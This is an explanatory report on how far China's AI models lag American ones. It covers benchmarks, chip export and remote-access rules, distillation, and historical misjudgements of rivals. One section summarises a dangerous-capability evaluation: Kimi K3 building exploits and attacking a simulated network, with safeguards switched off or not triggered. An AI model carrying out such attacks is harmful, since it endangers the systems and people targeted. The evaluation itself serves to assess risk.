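Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, gives a lag of six and a half months "across dozens of AI tests", but this figure may well come from the same index, so it may not be independent confirmation.

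### The American government's tests

The US government runs its own comparisons through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate how able each model is and how hard each task is, based on which models solved which tasks. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

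chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI measures model ability and task difficulty on the same scale. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and every 400 extra points of ability multiply its odds of success by ten. CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

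DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, scored 800 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that month, scored 1,260. A 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI (2026) put China about eight months behind.

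The gap varied enormously between tests:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
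| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 39 |

The school mathematics tests are now too easy to distinguish the two models. Someone could cite only the first two rows to argue that China has caught up, or only the last two to argue that it is far behind.

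CAISI's other evaluations had similar results. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on performance and cost. That November, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared Zhipu's June 2026 model with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months old.

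### The gap in hacking

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, causing the greatest alarm in Washington since DeepSeek's R1. A week later, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only the model's hacking ability.

ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 turned none of the flaws into the most serious kind of attack, which lets a hacker run any code on the target's machine, while the American models did so for an average of 20.

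In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so completing the attack doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

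UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. The testers switched off the outer safeguards that normally make the American models refuse such work. That is the right way to compare what the models can do, but someone with an ordinary account would get less help from the American models than the testers did. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

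These scores don't translate directly into months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an earlier UK AISI analysis that put open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. In The Decoder's view, the K3 results fit this pattern.

### Why "3 percent" and "seven months" can both be reported

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap at 2.7 percent in 2026. Its previous edition based the comparison on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The 2.7 percent figure almost certainly comes from the same ratings.

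Arena's ratings work much like those of chess players. The top models are at around 1,500, so a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points. The chance that voters prefer the better model is then:

1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) = 0.56, or 56 percent

The American model wins 56 votes out of 100 and the Chinese model 44, a small but real advantage. The percentage gap between their ratings means little, because the scale's zero is arbitrary and only differences in points matter. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, voters would still prefer the American model 56 percent of the time, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6 percent.

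Voting also tends to make the gap look small. Many Arena users ask for things that both models can do well, such as a polite email, so they choose by taste. On CAISI's scale, as on Arena's, 400 points represents a tenfold change in odds, but CAISI's gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro was 460 points, more than ten times the Arena gap. The two measure different things, and a model that can write a good email may not be able to find its way through a company's network.

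Epoch's index allows a direct conversion between months and points. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a lag of seven months is:

15 × 7/12 = 8.75, or about 9 points

This is slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is less than 6 percent of a score of around 160, but it represents seven months of work at the world's leading laboratories. Similarly, on 20 April Kimi K2.6 was 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best American model, a gap that could accurately be described as either 4 percent or five months.

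The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models on its Intelligence Index, which *GLM-5 Scales Up* describes as a weighted average, in early 2026, of ten tests of economically useful work. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The Chinese score was 28 percent lower, ten times the Stanford percentage. A score of zero means more on this index than on Arena, but the percentage still depends on the choice of tests, because easy tests raise both scores and make the gap look smaller.

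### What distorts the measurements

The most serious problem is that models may have been trained on the tests. A public test's questions and answers can end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose. Developers can also keep adjusting a model until its public scores improve. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old, whereas CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them were not public.

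GLM-5.2 also came closer to Claude Opus 4.6 on a public test than on a private one. It scored 75 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified, against 79 percent for Claude. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it scored 42 percent against 60 percent. The wider gap on PortBench could mean that Zhipu tuned the model for public tests, but PortBench also tests a different skill, rewriting whole programs, and GLM-5.2 may simply be worse at it.

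Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has an unusually strong reason to care about public test scores. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, and by July its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that rankings such as the Artificial Analysis index directly affect its share price. American companies can also tune models for tests, but Epoch AI cites evidence that scores drop more on private tests for open-weight models than for closed ones.

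CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, so its results also deserve some scepticism. But it took steps to treat the Chinese models fairly. It reproduced some of the developers' own results to check that it was running the models correctly, and it used a mathematics prompt that Zhipu had recommended. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. That difference is larger than the gap between the two countries' models on most of the mathematics tests, so the choice of prompt could have changed which country appeared to be ahead.

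From January to May 2026, Epoch found the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones on average, and 8 points behind on its index. UK AISI's figure of four to seven months is also for open models. These figures are a rough but reasonable proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The proxy would fail if an American company released the best open model, or if Chinese companies kept their best models closed, as Alibaba has done with Qwen 4.

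Release dates can also misstate the gap, because companies use their models internally before selling them. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January, spends five months testing it and releases it in June. A Chinese laboratory finishes an equally good model in July and releases it immediately. The release dates are one month apart, but the Chinese laboratory reached that level six months later. Anthropic's delayed release of Claude Mythos shows that American companies sometimes hold models back, and Epoch warns that this may make its estimate of the gap too small. Chinese companies could also be hiding better models, though they have a commercial reason to release them while they can still compete.

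A change of method can shift the estimated lag as much as real progress does. Epoch's average lag for open models in early 2026 was four months if catching up meant being statistically hard to distinguish from the closed model, and six months if it meant having a higher estimated score.

Small corrections to scores can change the estimated lag considerably. In Epoch's earlier data, the best Chinese model on 1 December 2025 scored 145.3, more than 1 point below OpenAI's o3 from April, at 146.8, which gives a lag of seven and a half months. Epoch's later data puts DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December, at 146.5 and o3 at 147.3. They are less than 1 point apart, so they count as equal. No clearly better American model appeared until GPT-5 in August, so the lag on the same day falls to less than four months. A correction of about 2 points halved the lag because the best American score had hardly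 changed between April and August. A lag in months is therefore least reliable when the top score has barely changed for some time. Averages over many months, like Epoch's figure of seven months, are less affected than figures for a single day.

Cost affects how useful a model is and what its score means. Chinese models often cost less per token, the small unit of text used to measure usage, but a model that needs more tokens to solve a problem can still cost more overall. CAISI therefore compared the cost of completed tasks. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

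If an evaluator gives every model the same number of tokens, the comparison ignores price. A cheaper model could make more attempts than an expensive one for the same money, and might solve more tasks. This would narrow the gap for a customer with a fixed budget, but it would matter less to a government that wanted the most capable model at any price.

### The claim that the gap narrowed

In July 2026 several outlets reported that China had nearly caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied mainly on Arena's rankings, where Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at building the visible parts of websites. In the general text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk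 from months to weeks", citing K3 and a new model from Alibaba, which owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post.

Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 third in the world. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind. But he told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

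Whether China's best models are only "weeks" behind depends on which tests count. The claim is understandable, since K3 beat a model that had been the best Anthropic sold only weeks before. On the 35 tests that Moonshot chose and published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 percent, below the 41 percent that CAISI had reported for GPT-5.5, which was already nearly three months old when K3 came out.

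K3 was still a real advance. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack, whereas GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking a month earlier, had reached only step 11. But ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis because American companies had released new models. The July articles had therefore measured the gap when it was bound to look smallest.

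In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. That figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. It is a separate estimate from Stanford's 2.7 percent. The fall from 15 to 3 percent suggests rapid progress on whatever Bloomberg measured, but it cannot be converted into months without the underlying scores. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months, a general judgement that he did not tie to a particular test.

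China Daily also noted that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Popularity is a poor guide to ability, because developers often choose the cheapest model that can do the job. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) said the gap was "narrower than benchmarks suggest", but linked this to China's engineers and the growing market share of its open models. Those strengths matter to a bank's clients, but they do not make today's Chinese models more capable.

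Qian criticised this way of reasoning in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026). She noted that evaluations over the previous year had consistently found China behind, while commentators kept describing it as catching up. She thought they often treated China's ambitions and resources as achievements. This explains many of the more excited claims, though K3's results were a good reason to reconsider.

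### The claim that the gap widened

By late November the reporting had reversed. Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. That figure is a projection, and nobody had measured a lag of that size in autumn 2026. The article's main measurement is the gap of 65 to 47 on Artificial Analysis.

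The 18-point gap in November is large, but it can't be compared directly with the gap in February, when GLM-5 scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, 3 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between, so the scores are on different scales. According to Tom's Hardware, it revised its method again only weeks before the November comparison, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. Measuring how much further behind China has fallen would require running the February and November models on the same version of the index.

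The new tests probably don't explain the whole gap, because American companies had also released much stronger models. When an American company releases a better model, the gap in points grows immediately. The release doesn't by itself lengthen the lag in months, which depends on how long ago American models passed the level China's have now reached. Tom's Hardware started from Epoch's estimate of six to seven months and reasoned that newer models such as Fable 5.2 had probably widened the gap, but that reasoning applies only to the gap in points.

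The evidence fits a fairly steady gap of around half a year between China's best models and those of the US, with large swings as each country's companies release new models. Epoch's estimate for autumn 2026 is close to its average for 2023 to 2025, and UK AISI's figures suggest that open models have caught up somewhat in hacking since early 2025. These figures would not yet show a slowdown in China after the autumn.

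Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. If the lag remains six to seven months, a Chinese model should match it in March or April 2027. If none does until June, the nine-month forecast will have been about right.

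## How much does China depend on American chips and models?

Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips and models. American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, though this estimate is imprecise because it includes chips that companies bought in secret. Learning from American models may also have roughly halved China's lag behind the US, but that estimate is imprecise too because it is based on a few experiments.

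### Where Chinese developers get compute

China's own AI chips come mainly from Huawei, which designs them, and SMIC, the state-backed foundry that makes them. SMIC can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, because the Dutch and American governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. US rules have barred the sale of this memory to China since December 2024. In 2026 only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips used Chinese-made memory. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

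Some of Huawei's chips contain dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC made about 3 million of these dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of the export rules. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about 1 million Nvidia H100s, the standard unit for such comparisons.

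Licensed imports have added less than Washington expected. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, but Chinese customs officers were told to block it the same month. The commentator Jordamøn (2026) notes in *Two Can Play at That Game* that Nvidia had earned nothing from these sales by April. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are meant for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits.

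The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that smuggled chips make up about a fifth of China's supply, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In one case, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. But enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

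Renting chips was simpler and, until November 2026, apparently legal. A 2023 rule banned the export of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly address data centres that kept the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them. Many data centres in Southeast Asia sold time this way. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding their training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

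IFP estimated that rented chips make up nearly a quarter of China's supply. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated a fifth, down from ChinaTalk's estimate of more than a third in April. The lower estimate is based on a new model of Chinese compute, which shows how uncertain these shares are.

Rented chips matter more than their share suggests, because most are in large clusters that can train frontier models. ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips provide a third of the Chinese compute suitable for frontier training, the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Anthropic was using roughly that much compute at the end of 2025.

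### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against these rentals on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. The main provisions of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) are:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will give Chinese-owned companies a "significant volume" of compute. This applies to other countries under a US arms embargo as well.
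- Data centres that already serve such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
- Foundries have fewer ways to show that they may make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries without a licence.

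National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by renting a Chinese company 500 H100s at one site and 300 at another.

BIS said that such computing power could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction, spy or carry out cyberattacks. It exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses the next video on a social network. This exemption could become a large loophole. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor have about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with Chinese tenants. The company that runs the two largest gets 69 percent of its revenue from a short-video company,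 probably ByteDance. BIS would have to check whether this customer uses the chips to recommend videos or to train a language model, which is hard to tell from outside.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that its export regulations did not cover companies selling computing capacity, since they ship nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this support suggests BIS thought it needed the bill. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered rentals all along.

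Enforcement may be a bigger problem. BIS will decide each application individually and has published no criteria. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the department that has to enforce it did not draft it.

ChinaTalk measured the rule's possible effect as a delay, the number of extra months China would need to reach a given level of compute. Each additional 10 percent of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would therefore require stopping somewhat less than 60 percent of that compute. It would not necessarily set Chinese models back by six months, because developers can partly compensate by copying.

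Chinese companies expect to be affected. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has postponed releases. The large companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and profits from other businesses, but start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have less to fall back on. Middlemen may still find computing capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

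### The listing of Megaspeed

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and six other firms to its Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to send them goods covered by US export rules, and officials will presume that applications should be refused. The listing cites a "significant risk" that the firms are or could become involved in diverting advanced computing products to unauthorised users. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that the listing does not name the products or the recipients. The listing therefore supports a suspicion of diversion but does not establish how many chips, if any, reached China.

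US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the company says it complies with the law. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, 17 months before the US government acted, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the US blacklisting of Megaspeed would have almost no effect on its purchases of Nvidia chips, because the listing omits a footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made products, and most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. BIS rejected his reading. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the gap probably affects only less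 powerful chips.

The delay is better evidence about enforcement than the footnote is. The department had listed no new companies since October 2025. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that it had held back more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, while the administration tried to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

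### Six times, 16 times or 50 times

Published figures for the American advantage in compute differ widely, mainly because they count different things.

| US advantage | What it compares | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 times | All AI compute installed in the United States, against all compute available to Chinese firms | Rhodium Group |
| About 16 times | Compute available to the top American laboratories, against that of Chinese laboratories, including what they rent abroad | IFP |
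| About 50 times | Production of AI computing power | 80,000 Hours |

The American lead in compute can be larger between the top laboratories than it is overall. Suppose the United States has 60 units of compute and Chinese firms have 10, a ratio of six. If the top American laboratories control 32 units and their Chinese competitors control two, the ratio between the laboratories is 16. The remaining chips might be used for cloud customers or video recommendations. The ratio for production is higher still because it counts only Chinese-made chips on China's side, and much of the compute Chinese firms use comes from American chips.

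80,000 Hours presents the 16 as a comparison between the two countries, which readers could easily misread. The figure for laboratories better indicates who can train the strongest model next year. Rhodium's broader count is more useful for judging how many people and businesses each country could serve with AI, or how much compute a government could gather in an emergency.

In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated how the broader ratio would change under two American policies. Under the transactional policy, President Trump would let Chinese companies rent American AI compute, but only through large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the government would enforce the limits on rental, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

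| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would double the advantage within about a year, from six times to 12 times. By 2030, however, its size would depend mostly on Chinese factories. Rhodium thought the most likely outcome was an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

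### How distillation works

Chinese laboratories can make up for part of this shortage by learning from American models. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. The developer collects a large number of tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if it can see it.
3. It removes bad answers. With code, it can run each program and keep those that work.
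4. It trains its own model to predict the saved answers word by word, adjusting the model's parameters until it tends to produce similar ones.
5. It improves the result with further training of its own.

Distillation saves money by skipping the trial and error of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, its developer pays for all 1,000, while a company that distils the finished model pays for one answer. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024.

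DeepSeek tested distillation on its own models. It trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The experiment shows that distillation works, but because both models were DeepSeek's, it does not show that the company copied anyone else's.

The evidence of copying comes largely from the American companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest and wants Congress to outlaw distillation on this scale, but it can also see its own traffic. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence because the internet is full of text from both, and a model could learn the names from that text.

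Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning works best against distillation in subjects like mathematics, where the answer may be a single number, and less well in programming, where a customer has to see the code and the steps the model took. Programming is also the skill that most directly speeds up AI research.

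### Following close behind

Distillation is only one advantage of following the leaders. A separate ChinaTalk article calls the overall advantage "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A follower knows which methods work before spending money on them. It can also read about promising techniques, buy training data and practice tasks for far less than the leaders paid a few months earlier, and perhaps benefit from theft.

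The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag, about seven months, and adds the time that following saves, which it takes from IFP. IFP first used the past relationship between compute and capability to calculate that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then used the few available experiments, including those with DeepSeek's R1, to estimate that distillation closes about six and a half months of that lead.

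Sixteen is four doublings, so IFP's figures imply that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

The formula gives a lag of 13 months for a compute ratio of 16 and 6.5 months for a ratio of 4. Distillation therefore helps Chinese laboratories as much as four times as many chips would, as 80,000 Hours describes it. By the same formula, halving their compute would eventually add just over three months to their lag. This modest effect helps explain why Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones with so few chips.

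The formula assumes that compute will keep producing progress at the past rate, and it leaves out differences in skill. If Chinese researchers get more from each chip, some of the months that IFP attributes to distillation may come from their own work. ChinaTalk doubts this, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries also reach American companies. Its argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much is due to distillation and how much to Chinese researchers' own work.

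Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gave a lower estimate. He thought a gap of three to six months could "almost double" without distillation, to a total of up to about a year. ChinaTalk's writer would add two months to the American lead to account for models that companies have built but not yet released. The total of 13 to 14 months is best read as the middle of a wide range. Even if American companies stopped all copying, the gap would take time to grow that large, because Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned.

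### Copied or original?

After a seven-month joint inquiry, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP stated as settled fact that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on American models. They added that American firms help to supply the data. Their chairmen wrote in the foreword that Beijing was "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The inquiry drew on company documents, briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and classified material that the public cannot check.

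China denies the accusation, as the Associated Press reported in September, and several leading Chinese laboratories also dispute that distillation explains their progress. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling any outside model. One reported reason was fear of the White House. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites another reason, reported by the Chinese outlet LatePost, which is that Zhang thought copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make Claude hard to overtake. The ban suggests that he thought people in his company were tempted to distil, but also that ByteDance, one of China's richest developers, thinks it can manage without distillation.

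Chinese laboratories have done original work. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, stores a compressed record of the text a model has processed, which saves memory and lets each chip do more work. China also has plenty of talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, and a growing number stay.

A company can invent a cheaper way to run a model and still train it on answers from another company's model, so the original research doesn't refute the committees. But "much" can mean anything from a quarter to nearly all. If IFP is right, distillation closes about half of the lead that compute alone would give the United States, which is enough to justify "much". A laboratory would still need its own engineers to turn 180 million messages into a frontier model, so this doesn't mean that half of what a Chinese model can do is stolen.

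### Do export controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

The main objection to export controls is that they force China to build the industry they are meant to hold back. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that they have already encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own technology and rely less on hardware. Jordamøn adds that the US government has repeatedly withdrawn and restored access to American chips, so no Chinese planner could safely depend on them.

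Chinese production of AI chips is growing. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which helps to run DeepSeek's V4, entered mass production in April 2026 with a target of 750,000 chips by the end of the year. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion. SMIC planned to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips, an older generation than TSMC's best. But AI chips are of limited use without enough fast memory. CXMT has started to make HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable.

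Efficiency cannot fully replace hardware. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that at the frontier "you need both". He was impressed by DeepSeek's engineering but thought it best suited to following other developers at low cost.

The Chinese effort may also be only partly a response to the controls. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. The controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, but the fund and the decision to block the H200 suggest that Beijing is determined to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them.

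Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the objection. If Chinese chip production would grow quickly under strict enforcement but slowly under a transactional policy, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027. If Chinese production would grow at the same rate under both policies, strict enforcement would also leave the United States further ahead in 2030.

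The objection is stronger for the years after 2030. If China made enough good chips of its own, Washington could no longer slow its developers by withholding Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, uses this possibility to argue for selling China more chips now. His company would profit from those sales, and Beijing has refused the H200, which suggests it would not let Chinese developers become as dependent on Nvidia as he hopes.

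## Have claims about a rival's lead been right before?

American claims about a rival's lead have often been wrong, in both directions. The United States overestimated Germany's atomic bomb project and the Soviet missile force, but expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. In January 2025, many people also read too much into the success of DeepSeek's R1. The German case is the most relevant to a national AI programme. Gibbons notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and the first Manhattan Project began partly because scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

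### The German atomic bomb

Scientists in the United States, many of them refugees from the Nazis, believed that Germany was working on an atomic bomb and might be ahead. Their evidence mostly showed that Germany might be able to build a bomb, not that anyone there was building one. Otto Hahn's laboratory in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible. Werner Heisenberg, whom American physicists greatly admired, had stayed in Germany. The country also controlled uranium mines at Joachimsthal, in what had been Czechoslovakia, and Hitler often boasted of secret weapons.

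In late 1943 General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, created the Alsos mission to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Its soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies through Europe, seizing papers and questioning physicists. By the end of 1944 the mission had concluded that German scientists were still at the experimental stage and that there was no threat of a German bomb. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt an industrial programme like the American one. Its last large reactor experiment, at Haigerloch in early 1945, never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had managed in December 1942.

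In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA historian Steury (2005) wrote in passing that Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. The evidence from Alsos and Haigerloch contradicts this.

By the time Alsos reported, the fear had led Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers to attack a plant in Norway that made heavy water for reactors. Allied troops had also prepared for the Germans to use radioactive poisons on the Normandy beaches, which they never did. Above all, the fear had helped to create the Manhattan Project, which continued after the original reason for it had gone. The main factories were largely built, the war against Japan was continuing, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because Germany had no bomb, but nearly all his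 colleagues stayed.

It was reasonable to take the danger of a German atomic bomb seriously in 1941, when nobody in Washington could rule it out. But a programme started to guard against a rival can acquire other purposes, and evidence that the rival is less of a threat is then no longer enough to stop it.

### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. It launched the Sputnik satellite in October. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Politicians compared such estimates with American plans and warned of a "missile gap". In 1959 the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that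 the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

The agencies had good evidence that the missile worked, because they could track its test flights, but they knew very little about how many the Soviets were making. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

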